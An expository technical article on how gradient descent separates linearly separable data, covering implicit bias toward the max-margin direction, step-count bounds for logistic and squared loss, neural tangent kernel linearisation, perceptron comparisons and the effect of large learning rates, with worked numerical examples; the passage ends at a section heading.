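# Stopping time, implicit bias and data separation in gradient descent for overparameterised networks

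## Gradient descent, separation and what a stopping time is

Gradient descent is the standard procedure for fitting a model's parameters to data. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed it in 1847, and variants of it train most neural networks today. It starts from some initial parameters and, at each step, moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. The stopping time is the step at which training ends.

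For a simple model with few parameters and many examples, the loss usually has one lowest point, and extra steps only bring the parameters closer to it. Most neural networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and they can fit almost any labelling of those examples. Many parameter settings then fit the data perfectly, and the stopping time affects which one training produces.

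### The update and the loss

Take n training examples, each an input vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of its output wᵀxᵢ. Write zᵢ for label times output, yᵢwᵀxᵢ, which is positive exactly when example i lies on the correct side. The logistic loss of one example is ln(1 + exp(−zᵢ)). It equals ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at zᵢ = 0 and shrinks towards zero as zᵢ grows, without ever reaching it. Averaged over the data, the loss is

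L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ)),

and one step of gradient descent is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) = wₜ + (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢwₜᵀxᵢ)).

Here t is the iteration count and η is the learning rate, or step size. Each step adds a weighted combination of the examples to w. An example on the decision boundary has weight 1/2, a badly misclassified one has weight near 1, and one classified correctly by a wide margin has weight near 0.

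The product ηt is the training time. When η is small, halving it and doubling t gives almost the same weights, because the weights after t steps are close to the point that a continuous curve, the gradient flow, reaches at time ηt. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) therefore plots its results against ηt.

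Separation means that every training example is on the correct side, so zᵢ > 0 for all n examples. The margin γ is the largest value that the smallest zᵢ in the training set can take when the weight vector has length one, and the vector that achieves it is the max-margin direction. Doubling all the inputs doubles γ, so a margin means little unless the scale of the inputs is fixed. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) follows the usual convention of giving every input length one. The running example has n = 1,000 such inputs, a margin of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1.

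Wu and colleagues explain why overparameterisation makes linear separation easy. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n inputs, and let y be the vector of labels. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least n input dimensions, then w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y solves Xw = y, so every output equals its label. This holds even if the labels are random.

The loss also gives a test for separation. A misclassified example has zᵢ ≤ 0 and contributes at least ln 2 to the sum, so if the average loss is at or below (ln 2)/n, every example is classified correctly. In the running example that threshold is 0.000693, a thousandth of the loss at w = 0.

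### Many weight vectors separate the same data

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its results on a small data set in the plane. The two positive examples are at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the two negative examples are at (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The weight vector w points from the origin, and the decision boundary passes through the origin at right angles to it. The max-margin direction is 45 degrees above the horizontal, with a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41. Vectors pointing due right or straight up also classify all four points correctly, with a margin of 0.5. More generally, w separates the data if its angle, measured counterclockwise from due right, is between about −18 and 108 degrees.

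Adding a fifth example, with a positive label, at (4, 0) leaves the max-margin direction at 45 degrees, because the new point is further from that boundary than the others. Starting from w = 0 with η = 1, gradient descent does the following.

| Step | Weight vector | Angle | Smallest zᵢ ÷ length of w | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | none | none | 0.693 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.40) | 27° | 1.12 | 0.221 |
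| 2 | (1.00, 0.60) | 31° | 1.20 | 0.152 |
| 3 | (1.14, 0.75) | 33° | 1.24 | 0.116 |
| limit | length grows without bound | 45° | 1.41 | 0 |

The first step already separates the data, but it points too far to the right because all five examples enter with weight 1/2 and the distant one supplies half of the horizontal pull. At the second step the weight of the distant example has dropped to 0.04, and the update points at almost exactly 45 degrees. The weights in every row after the first classify the training set perfectly, but they classify some new points differently. The weights at step 1 put the point (−1, 1.5) in the negative class, while the limiting direction puts it in the positive class.

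Soudry and colleagues proved that the last row of the table is typical. For every linearly separable data set and any small enough learning rate, the length of w diverges and its direction converges to the max-margin direction, even though no term in the loss rewards a large margin. Such a preference among solutions that fit equally well is called implicit bias, or implicit regularisation. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this bias concerns direction, since multiplying a separating vector by a large constant lowers the loss and leaves every prediction unchanged.

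Implicit bias depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Soudry and colleagues stretched the second coordinate of their data set by a factor of 20 and trained on it with gradient descent and with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each coordinate. Both reached zero training error, but after two million passes over the data, the weights trained with Adam still did not point in the max-margin direction.

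### Summed and averaged losses

Values of η are not always directly comparable between papers. Wu and colleagues average the loss over the examples, as above, and so do Ji and Telgarsky, but Soudry and colleagues sum it. The gradient of the sum is n times the gradient of the average, so a step with learning rate η on the summed loss is the same as one with learning rate nη on the averaged loss. In the running example, η = 1 on the average corresponds to η = 0.001 on the sum.

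The difference can be larger than the effect being compared. Suppose a paper reports separating 1,000 examples after 100 steps at η = 0.01 on the summed loss. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a training time of 1. In terms of the averaged loss, the learning rate is 10 and the training time is 1,000, so a run at η = 1 on the averaged loss would need about 1,000 steps to get as far, provided both learning rates count as small.

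The learning rates covered by the result of Soudry and colleagues depend on whether the loss is summed or averaged over examples. For the summed logistic loss, the result requires a learning rate below 8/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. If the inputs have length one, σ² is at most the number of examples n, so any rate below 8/n qualifies. For 1,000 examples, this limit is 0.008 on the summed loss and 8 on the average loss, so the running example's η = 1 on the average loss is well below it.

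Loss thresholds also change with the convention, so the separation test (ln 2)/n for the average loss becomes ln 2 for the summed loss. Some papers use both conventions. For example, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses the total loss in its equations and the average loss in its plots. All step counts from here on refer to the averaged loss.

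### Three ways to choose a stopping time

The simplest stopping time is a fixed number of steps, set before training begins. Ji and Telgarsky give a formula for a sufficient number in terms of the sample size, the margin, the learning rate and the target loss. But practitioners rarely know the margin in advance, and a number large enough for hard data wastes steps on easy data.

A rule that fires monitors the run and ends it when some condition holds, such as when no training examples are misclassified or when the average loss falls to (ln 2)/n. On the five points above, the number of misclassified examples reaches zero at step 1, but the loss does not fall below its threshold of 0.139 until step 3. The loss condition is sufficient for separation but far from necessary. Its advantage is that it leads to a stable state. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*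 (2026) proves that, for learning rates that shrink over time, the loss stays at or below (ln 2)/n from some step onwards, so no example becomes misclassified again.

On a real network, a stopping rule that waits for separation can take a long time to trigger. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The training error was 4% after 50 passes over the data, 0.6% after 200, 0.07% after 400, and 0% at the next reported measurement, after 2,000. Of the 50,000 training images, the network classified about 48,000 correctly after 50 passes but still misclassified about 35 after 400.

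Stopping rules can also aim at good predictions instead of a perfect fit. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) gives one for regression with noisy measurements. The rule adds up the step sizes and stops training when the sum crosses a threshold that depends on the noise level and on the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the training inputs. It needs no held-out data. In a simulation with 100 examples and a step size of 0.25, the prediction error reached its minimum within roughly 20 iterations, a training time of about 5, and then rose as the model began to fit the noise.

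An oracle stopping time depends on the true distribution, which is known only in simulations and proofs. Wu and colleagues stop at the first iteration where the training loss falls to the level that the true weight vector, or a truncated version of it, attains on the same data. They say this is "not a practical algorithm", but it provides a benchmark for what a perfectly tuned stopping time could achieve. A theorem about the oracle does not establish whether tuning the stopping time on held-out data would come close to that benchmark.

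### Linearising a network around its initial weights

Everything so far concerned a linear classifier. The output of a neural network is not linear in its weights, but a first-order approximation can make it so. Let f(x; W) be the output of a network with weights W, and W₀ the random weights with which training starts. Then, for W close to W₀,

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ⟨∇f(x; W₀), W − W₀⟩,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The right-hand side is a linear model. Its inputs are the gradients ∇f(x; W₀), which depend on x in a complicated way but stay fixed during training, and its weight vector is the displacement W − W₀.

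The approximation is useful for a wide network because such a network needs only small weight changes. Ji and Telgarsky study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ max(0, wₛᵀx),

in which each aₛ is a random sign that stays fixed and training adjusts only the neurons' weight vectors wₛ. The number m is the width. For an input of length one, moving a single neuron a distance c/√m changes the output by at most c/m. If all m neurons move that far in a helpful direction, the changes add up to as much as c. With m = 10,000 and c = 10, each neuron travels 0.1, while its initial weight vector has a length of about 10 if the input has 100 dimensions. Few neurons switch between active and inactive over such a short distance, so the gradients barely change and the linear model remains accurate.

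In the kernel regime, or lazy training, the weights move so little that the linear model describes the network. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, and found that the relative change in the input and output weights fell in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Increasing the width is one of several ways to reach this regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) argues that rescaling the output does the same for essentially any parametric model, if its initial output is close to zero.

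The word "kernel" comes from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs x and x′ is the inner product of the network's gradients at those inputs, ⟨∇f(x; W), ∇f(x′; W)⟩. It measures how much a gradient step taken to correct the output at x′ also changes the output at x. Jacot and colleagues showed that, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training.

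Jacot and colleagues define the network with factors like 1/√m, which shrink the gradients, so a larger learning rate is needed to compensate. They used a learning rate of 1.0 and compared the resulting behaviour to that of a conventional network of width 100 trained at 0.01.

The definition of the margin also carries over. The NTK margin is the margin of the linear problem in which each input xᵢ is replaced by its gradient ∇f(xᵢ; W₀). Ji and Telgarsky use the infinite-width version, which is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. For random labels it can be as small as order 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. A margin of 0.1 at that sample size therefore suggests that the labels have some real relation to the inputs.

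### The form of a separation guarantee

Theorems about separation by wide networks share a common form. Given n examples with NTK margin γ, a learning rate η and a small failure probability δ, there are numbers M and T such that a network of width at least M, trained by gradient descent for at least T steps, classifies all n examples correctly with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the initial weights. M and T both grow as the margin shrinks.

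Individual theorems differ from this template in ways that matter for a stopping time. Ji and Telgarsky bound the average training loss over the first T steps by a target ε. If ε = (ln 2)/n, at least one of those T iterates separates the training data, because at least one has a loss no higher than the average. That iterate need not be the last, so anyone using the theorem has to keep the weights with the lowest training loss so far. Ji and Telgarsky's bound on test error is for those same weights.

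Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a version fully verified in the proof checker Lean, with explicit width conditions and probability at least 1 − δ. It covers gradient flow, so it uses a training time instead of a step count, and it bounds the squared distance between the network's outputs and the labels. When the labels are ±1, this bound also yields separation. An output on the wrong side differs from its label by at least 1, so every example is classified correctly once the total squared distance drops below 1.

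M and T are sufficient values. A narrower network may separate the same data, and a wide network may separate it long before step T. If two papers give values of T that differ by a factor of ten after conversion to the same loss, the difference may come entirely from the proofs.

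## How many steps separation takes with a small learning rate

For a linear model, about a page of algebra gives a number of steps sufficient to separate the data. The same algebra covers any model whose features stay fixed during training, so xᵢ can be a raw input or the gradient of a wide network's output at its initial weights. It assumes that every xᵢ has length at most one, the data have margin γ and training starts from w = 0. It also covers kernel models, because gradient descent from zero keeps w a weighted sum of the training vectors, so the outputs depend on the data only through the inner products xᵢᵀxⱼ.

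The argument bounds the loss and then applies the (ln 2)/n test for separation. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to turn loss bounds for several variants of gradient descent into step counts. More generally, if the average loss is p ln 2, at most a fraction p of the examples are misclassified.

Bounding the loss guarantees separation after a number of steps that grows only like 1/γ². Implicit bias also implies separation, since the weights must eventually separate the data if they converge to the max-margin direction, but the resulting guarantee takes far more steps. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a convergence rate of only 1/ln t. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) notes that guaranteeing separation this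 way takes a number of steps exponential in 1/γ. With γ = 0.01, that is at least e¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants.

### The comparison inequality

On separable data the logistic loss has no minimiser, so a proof cannot track the distance from the weights to the optimum. It can track the distance to some fixed vector u instead. Wu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on early stopping, prove that if L is convex and β-smooth, and η ≤ 1/β, then for every u and every t > 0

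L(wₜ) + ‖wₜ − u‖²/(2ηt) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The second derivative of ln(1 + exp(−z)) is q(1 − q) with q = 1/(1 + exp(z)), so it is at most 1/4. If the inputs have length at most one, the average logistic loss is therefore 1/4-smooth, and the inequality holds for learning rates up to 4.

The proof starts by expanding the squared distance to u after one step:

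‖wₖ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖wₖ − u‖² + 2η⟨∇L(wₖ), u − wₖ⟩ + η²‖∇L(wₖ)‖².

A convex function lies above its tangents, so the inner product is at most L(u) − L(wₖ). Smoothness bounds the last term. A step of size η changes the loss by at most −η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(wₖ)‖², which for η ≤ 1/β is at most −(η/2)‖∇L(wₖ)‖². So η²‖∇L(wₖ)‖² is at most 2η(L(wₖ) − L(wₖ₊₁)). Putting both bounds into the expansion cancels L(wₖ) and leaves

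‖wₖ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖wₖ − u‖² + 2η(L(u) − L(wₖ₊₁)).

Summing this over the first t steps cancels all the distances except the first, ‖u‖², and the last, ‖wₜ − u‖². The loss falls at every step, so each L(wₖ₊₁) in the sum is at least L(wₜ). Dividing by 2ηt gives the inequality.

An earlier version in Ji and Telgarsky's *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) allows any learning rate η below 2/β, which is 8 here. Its right-hand side has an extra term, (ln 2)/(2t(1 − η/8)), which is negligible at the step counts below unless η is very close to 8.

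### Choosing the comparison vector

The inequality holds for every u, so the remaining task is to find one with both a low loss and a short length. Let w* be the max-margin direction and take u = (s/γ)w* for some number s > 0. Every example then has label times output at least s, so L(u) ≤ ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) ≤ e⁻ˢ. The length of u is s/γ. Dropping the distance term from the left-hand side gives

L(wₜ) ≤ e⁻ˢ + s²/(2γ²ηt).

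A larger s lowers the first term and raises the second. One simple choice splits the threshold (ln 2)/n equally between them. Setting e⁻ˢ = (ln 2)/(2n) gives s = ln(2n/ln 2), and the second term is small enough once

ηt ≥ n ln²(2n/ln 2) / (γ² ln 2).

A training time of order n ln²n/γ² is enough to separate the data. In the running example, s is 7.97, the comparison vector has length 80, and the bound is 9.2 million steps at η = 1.

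That number is partly due to the choice of s. Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 proof uses s = ln t, which has the advantage that one formula covers every t and does not involve n.

| Choice of s | Value in the running example | Sufficient steps at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ln(2n/ln 2) | 7.97 | 9.2 million |
| the value that minimises the bound | 8.98 | 7.1 million |
| ln t | 16.8 | 20.4 million |

All three rows describe the same run of gradient descent. The algorithm never uses u, which exists only in the proof.

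Most of the steps in the bound are needed to classify the last few examples correctly. By the same formula with a loss of p ln 2, 16,000 steps are enough to leave at most 10% of the examples misclassified, and 463,000 are enough for 1%. Neither figure depends on the sample size n, which enters the bound only because separation requires a misclassified fraction below 1/n.

### The perceptron's hundred corrections

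The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, goes through the examples one at a time and adds yᵢxᵢ to w only when it misclassifies example i. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that it makes at most 1/γ² of these corrections if the inputs have length at most one. In the running example, this bound is 100. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives the short proof.

Suppose the perceptron has made M corrections. Each one raises the component of w along w* by at least γ, so this component is at least Mγ. Each one also changes the squared length of w by 2yᵢwᵀxᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖². The first term is zero or negative because the example was on the wrong side, and the second is at most one, so the length of w is at most √M. A component cannot exceed the length, so Mγ ≤ √M, which gives M ≤ 1/γ².

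A correction takes less computation than a gradient step, since it uses one example rather than all 1,000. Finding the misclassified examples takes at most 101 passes over the data, because every pass except the last makes at least one correction. The whole procedure therefore reads the data no more often than 101 gradient steps do, which makes 9.2 million steps look very poor.

Novikoff's argument also works for gradient descent, and it explains the difference. Crawshaw and Liu (2026) observe in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* that each gradient step raises the component of w along w* by at least ηγG, where G is the average of the example weights 1/(1 + exp(zᵢ)). A misclassified example has a weight of at least 1/2, so while any example is misclassified, G is at least 1/(2n) and each step adds at least ηγ/(2n) to the component.

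The comparison inequality limits the length. While any example is misclassified, the loss is at least (ln 2)/n. Take u with s = ln(n/ln 2), so that L(u) is no higher than that. The inequality then gives ‖wₜ − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, and hence ‖wₜ‖ ≤ 2s/γ. Shamir uses the same bound on the length. If N is the number of steps at which some example is misclassified, then Nηγ/(2n) can be at most about 2s/γ, which gives

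N ≤ 4n ln(n/ln 2) / (ηγ²),

or 2.9 million in the running example at η = 1. This is a third of the earlier figure and has one logarithm fewer. The factor n that the perceptron avoids comes from averaging the loss. A single misclassified example moves the weights by at most η/n per gradient step, but by its full length in a perceptron correction.

### A data set with one awkward example

Some data sets do need a number of steps proportional to n/γ². Shamir constructed one with a large group of examples at one point and a small group at another, and proved that gradient descent with any learning rate up to 1 needs at least order n/γ² steps to classify them all correctly. With his constants and the running example's values, the lower bound is nearly 4,000 steps.

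The construction can be adjusted to have inputs of length one and a margin of exactly 0.1 by putting 999 positive examples at (1, 0) and one at (−0.98, 0.199). The max-margin direction is then (0.1, 0.995). With η = 1, the first step moves the weights to about (0.499, 0.0001), which classifies the 999 examples correctly. The large group keeps increasing the first coordinate, and after a few thousand steps the output on the single example has fallen to about −6.6. By then each example in the large group has a high output and contributes little to the gradient, so the single example can start to raise the second coordinate, but only by about 0.0002 per step. Approximating the updates by a continuous curve gives separation after about 220,000 steps.

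The perceptron separates the same data after two corrections. The first example at (1, 0) sets the weights to (1, 0), the odd example changes them to (0.02, 0.199), and every output is then positive.

So for 1,000 examples with margin 0.1 and η = 1, the worst case lies between about 220,000 and 2.9 million steps. The 9.2 million steps from the loss bound are enough to reach separation, but no such data set needs that many.

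On the five points in the plane, the loss reached its threshold two steps after separation, but the delay can be much longer. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) gives a data set of two points on which the loss after t steps is at least c/t, where the constant c depends on γ, whenever the learning rate is small enough that the loss never rises. If each point is copied n/2 times, the average loss and the path of the weights stay the same, so the step at which gradient descent separates the data does not depend on n. But the threshold falls to (ln 2)/n, and the loss takes at least cn/ln 2 steps to reach it, so with enough copies the loss criterion is met arbitrarily long after separation.

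### The squared loss

With the squared loss, one can solve for the whole path. Take L(w) = (1/(2n)) Σᵢ (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)² and let r be the vector of residuals, rᵢ = yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ. One step of gradient descent adds (η/n) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ to the weights. This changes the output on example i by (η/n) Σⱼ (xᵢᵀxⱼ)rⱼ. Collecting the inner products in the kernel matrix K, with entries Kᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀxⱼ, gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK/n) rₜ, and so rₜ = (I − ηK/n)ᵗ y,

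because the residuals at w = 0 are the labels. (Without the factor 1/2 in the loss, η becomes 2η throughout.)

The eigenvectors of K are patterns over the n training examples. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλⱼ/n. The diagonal entries of K are at most one, so no eigenvalue exceeds n, and for η ≤ 1 all these factors lie between 0 and 1. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue and it is positive, the length of the residual vector is at most √n · exp(−ηλt/n) after t steps. Once that length is below 1, every output is within 1 of its label and therefore on the correct side. This happens after

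t = n ln n / (2ηλ)

steps. In the running example at η = 1 that is 6,900 steps if λ = 0.5 and 345,000 if λ = 0.01.

The margin γ limits how large λ can be. The shortest vector w with wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ for all i has squared length yᵀK⁻¹y, which is at most n/λ. Rescaled to length one, it has a margin of at least √(λ/n), so γ² ≥ λ/n. The quantity n/λ in the step count is therefore at least 1/γ². It can be much larger, and it is infinite if two inputs coincide. Such data may still have a good margin, in which case the logistic bound still works.

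### Why small eigenvalues come last

Suppose the residuals form a unit eigenvector v of K with eigenvalue λ. The step then moves the weights by (η/n) Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ, and the squared length of that sum is vᵀKv = λ. When λ is small, the examples' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. The weights move a distance proportional to √λ, and that move changes the outputs by a further factor of √λ, so the change in the outputs is proportional to λ.

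The simplest case is two inputs of length one with inner product 0.99. The relevant eigenvalue of K is 1.99 when their labels are equal and 0.01 when they are opposite. At η = 1, the residual for equal labels falls to 0.5% of its initial value after one step. For opposite labels, it takes 138 steps to halve, because the weights have to grow along the small difference between the two inputs.

Gradient descent can separate the data early even when it fits the labels slowly. In this example, with opposite labels, both outputs have the correct sign after the first step but take a long time to approach ±1. Separation comes late when the patterns that gradient descent fits early leave some data point misclassified and only a slowly fitted pattern can correct it.

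The data set with the awkward example is in this situation. Its kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of about 1,000, one of 0.0396, and 998 equal to zero. The zero eigenvalues correspond to patterns that give identical inputs different labels. Identical inputs always have the same label in these data, so 0.0396 replaces λ in the formula. The first step fits the large group almost exactly and gives the awkward example an output of −0.978. The awkward example's residual then shrinks by about 0.004% per step and drops below 1 after about 17,000 steps, whereas the formula gives 87,000.

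Separation took about 220,000 steps with the logistic loss on the same data. The squared loss stops raising the large group's outputs once they reach 1, but the logistic loss keeps raising them to about 7.6, and the updates from the odd example have to offset all of that increase.

The logistic loss has no equally simple solution. Wu and colleagues note that its matrix of second derivatives changes as the weights move, so the formulas for least squares do not apply. The comparison inequality still applies because it needs only convexity and smoothness.

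### The sample size, the learning rate and the margin

The table shows how each bound changes when one quantity changes and the others keep their values from the running example. The squared-loss row assumes λ = 0.01 throughout.

| Bound | n = 1,000, γ = 0.1, η = 1 | n = 2,000 | γ = 0.05 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss below (ln 2)/n | 9.2 million | 21.6 million | 36.6 million | 18.3 million |
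| Logistic loss, steps with a misclassified example | 2.9 million | 6.4 million | 11.6 million | 5.8 million |
| Squared loss | 345,000 | 760,000 | 345,000 | 691,000 |
| Perceptron corrections | 100 | 100 | 400 | 100 |

The factor 1/γ² in the logistic bounds has two sources. With a small margin, each step makes less progress along w*, and the weights need a larger norm before every example has a large output. n and γ do not vary independently, because adding examples can only lower the margin or leave it unchanged.

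If the loss were summed over the training examples instead of averaged, the factor n would move from the bounds to the limit on the learning rate, and the number of steps at the largest allowed rate would stay the same.

The learning rate appears in both losses' bounds only through the training time ηt, so doubling η halves the number of steps. For the squared loss, we can check how closely the actual path follows this rule. With x = ηλⱼ/n, one step at learning rate 2η multiplies the residual by 1 − 2x, and two steps at η multiply it by (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x². These factors differ by x², which is less than two parts in a billion for the slow pattern in the data set with the awkward example.

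The rule holds if η is small enough that the loss falls at every step. Gong and Li (2026) note in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that the limit of 8 guarantees this for the logistic loss. At larger rates the loss can rise and oscillate before it settles, and the descent step in the proof of the comparison inequality no longer holds.

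## What a large learning rate does to the step count

With the squared loss, gradient descent diverges above the stability limit. Each step multiplies the residual along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλⱼ/n, so once ηλⱼ/n exceeds 2, the residual changes sign at every step and grows without bound. The logistic loss does not diverge like this when the data are separable. If the inputs have length at most one, so does its gradient, and no step moves the weights further than η. Its curvature also shrinks as the outputs grow, so weights that have moved far enough in a direction that separates the data reach a region where even a very large step is stable.

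Two positive examples, at (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.497), illustrate this. Their max-margin direction is (1, 0), with a margin of 0.1. Wu and colleagues used pairs of this shape in their 2024 lower bound on the loss. At η = 100, gradient descent from w = 0 gives the following.

| Step | Output on first example | Output on second example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 12.9 | −5.7 | 2.85 |
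| 2 | −11.3 | 7.1 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 38.7 | −17.1 | 8.55 |
| 4 | 14.4 | −4.2 | 2.12 |
| 12 | 43.7 | −13.0 | 6.52 |
| 13 | 19.4 | −0.2 | 0.387 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 0.0014 |

The weights swing up and down because each correction of one example overshoots and misclassifies the other. But both examples lie slightly to the right of the origin, so every correction also moves the weights to the right. After 14 steps the weights are far enough right that both outputs are positive, and from then on the loss only falls. The step at which this begins is the transition time.

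If only ηt mattered, the step count would be inversely proportional to η. The pair is separated after about 90 steps at η = 1 and after 12 at η = 8, as this rule predicts. At η = 100 the rule predicts a single step, but separation takes 14. However, gradient descent at η = 100 reaches a loss of 0.0014 in those 14 steps, while at η = 8 it needs nearly 9,000.

Researchers call the oscillating phase the edge of stability. The name comes from experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who found that when full-batch gradient descent trains a neural network, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near that value. Wu and colleagues use the name for any phase in which the loss is not yet falling steadily, and they note that their theory does not explain why a network's curvature rises.

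### The loss level that ends the oscillation

Wu and colleagues proved that once the average loss is at most 1/η, it falls at every later step. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, give a short proof that works up to 2/η. For inputs of length at most one, the curvature of the average logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself. This makes the curvature of ln L at most 1, and expanding ln L to second order along one step gives

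ln L(wₜ₊₁) − ln L(wₜ) ≤ −(η‖∇L(wₜ)‖²/L(wₜ)) · (1 − ηL(wₜ)/2).

The right-hand side is zero or negative whenever L(wₜ) ≤ 2/η. The loss then stays at or below 2/η, so the same argument applies at the next step.

This criterion also guarantees separation when η is greater than n/ln 2. A loss of 1/η is then below the (ln 2)/n threshold, so every example is classified correctly and stays that way as the loss keeps falling. In the running example n/ln 2 is 1,443, so a learning rate of 1,500 is large enough. At η = 100, reaching a loss of 1/η guarantees only that at most 14 of the 1,000 examples are misclassified.

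Gradient descent can separate the data well before the transition. In a simulation by Wen and colleagues with three examples in three dimensions, the loss kept oscillating after all three were correctly classified. A rule that ends training at the first step with no misclassified examples can therefore stop long before the loss settles.

### A bound that grows with the learning rate

The comparison inequality for small learning rates used the fall in the loss at each step to cancel the term η²‖∇L‖². Above the stability limit the loss may rise, so Wu and colleagues cancel that term differently. They add a second piece to the comparison vector u, of length η/(2γ) in the max-margin direction w*. Each gradient step has a component along w* of at least ηγG, where G is again the average example weight, and this is just enough to offset η²‖∇L‖². The result holds for every η, but it bounds the average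 loss over the first t steps instead of the latest loss:

(1/t) Σₖ L(wₖ) ≤ (1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²/4) / (γ²ηt).

The same argument limits the length of w to order η/γ, ignoring logarithms. While the loss is above 1/η, G is at least of order 1/η, so the component along w* grows by at least order γ per step. The oscillating phase can therefore last at most order η/γ² steps. With explicit constants, the loss reaches 1/η within

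(60/γ²) · max{η, n, e, ((η + n)/η) ln((η + n)/η)}

steps. After that it falls roughly like 1/(γ²ηt), so a larger η means a longer wait followed by a faster decrease. With a budget of T steps, Wu and colleagues balance the two by setting η = γ²T/120, which brings the final loss down to order ln²T/(γ⁴T²), well below the worst-case floor of order 1/T for runs whose loss never rises. The result requires a budget of at least 120n/γ², or 12 million steps in the running example. At that budget η is 1,000 and the guaranteed loss is about 0.00002, compared with about 0.00014 from the comparison inequality at η = 4.

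The learning rate η depends on the step budget T, so extending the budget means restarting the run to keep the guarantee. The method also needs a loss with a bounded slope. Wu and colleagues note that gradient descent with a large constant learning rate can fail to converge on separable data under the exponential loss exp(−z), even though this loss is almost identical to the logistic loss for well-classified examples.

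### Very large steps turn gradient descent into a perceptron

Tyurin (2024), in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*, explains why gradient descent still separates the data at any learning rate. As η grows, the weight of an example, 1/(1 + exp(zᵢ)), tends to 1 if the example is misclassified and to 0 if it is correctly classified. If the model's weights are divided by η, each update after the first step then adds the sum of the misclassified examples, divided by n. This is the batch perceptron, which, unlike Rosenblatt's algorithm, corrects all the misclassified examples at once. It needs at most n/γ² steps, or 100,000 in the running example. Tyurin's proof excludes data sets on which an example lands exactly on the boundary, but this happens for almost no data sets.

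The estimates in Tyurin's proofs also give a bound for ordinary gradient descent at finite η. Suppose some example is misclassified at each of the first T steps, and let S be the sum of G over those steps. The component of w along w* is at least ηγS. The squared length of w grows by at most 2ηG ln(2n − 1) + η²G per step, so it is at most S(2η ln(2n − 1) + η²). A component cannot exceed the length, which gives S ≤ (1 + 2 ln(2n − 1)/η)/γ². Each step contributes at least 1/(2n) to S, and so

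T ≤ (2n/γ²) · (1 + 2 ln(2n − 1)/η).

For small η the second term dominates, so doubling η roughly halves the bound. Once η passes 2 ln(2n − 1), which is about 15 for 1,000 examples, increasing it further reduces the bound much less. The bound is 3.2 million steps at η = 1 and 202,000 at η = 1,500, and it never drops below 200,000. Zhang and colleagues also note that a large constant rate lowers the loss faster but does not improve the order of the known n/γ² guarantee for finding a separator.

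The factor n is partly unavoidable. Crawshaw and Liu put one example at (γ, −γ) and the other n − 1 at (γ, √(1 − γ²)), and proved that for large η gradient descent misclassifies the first example for at least n/(16γ) steps. In the running example this bound is 625 steps, and computing the updates directly gives a little over 2,200. The first step moves the weights almost entirely towards the large group, which leaves the single example's output about 0.045η below zero. Each later step raises that output by only 0.00002η, because the example has a small norm and its contribution is divided by n. Both amounts scale with η, so raising η further does not reduce the number of steps.

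The loss is a poor measure of progress in this phase. Tyurin trained linear classifiers on 5,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10 and found that the learning rates that separated the data fastest, between 1 and 100, also produced the highest losses along the way.

### Why the learning rate drops out in two dimensions

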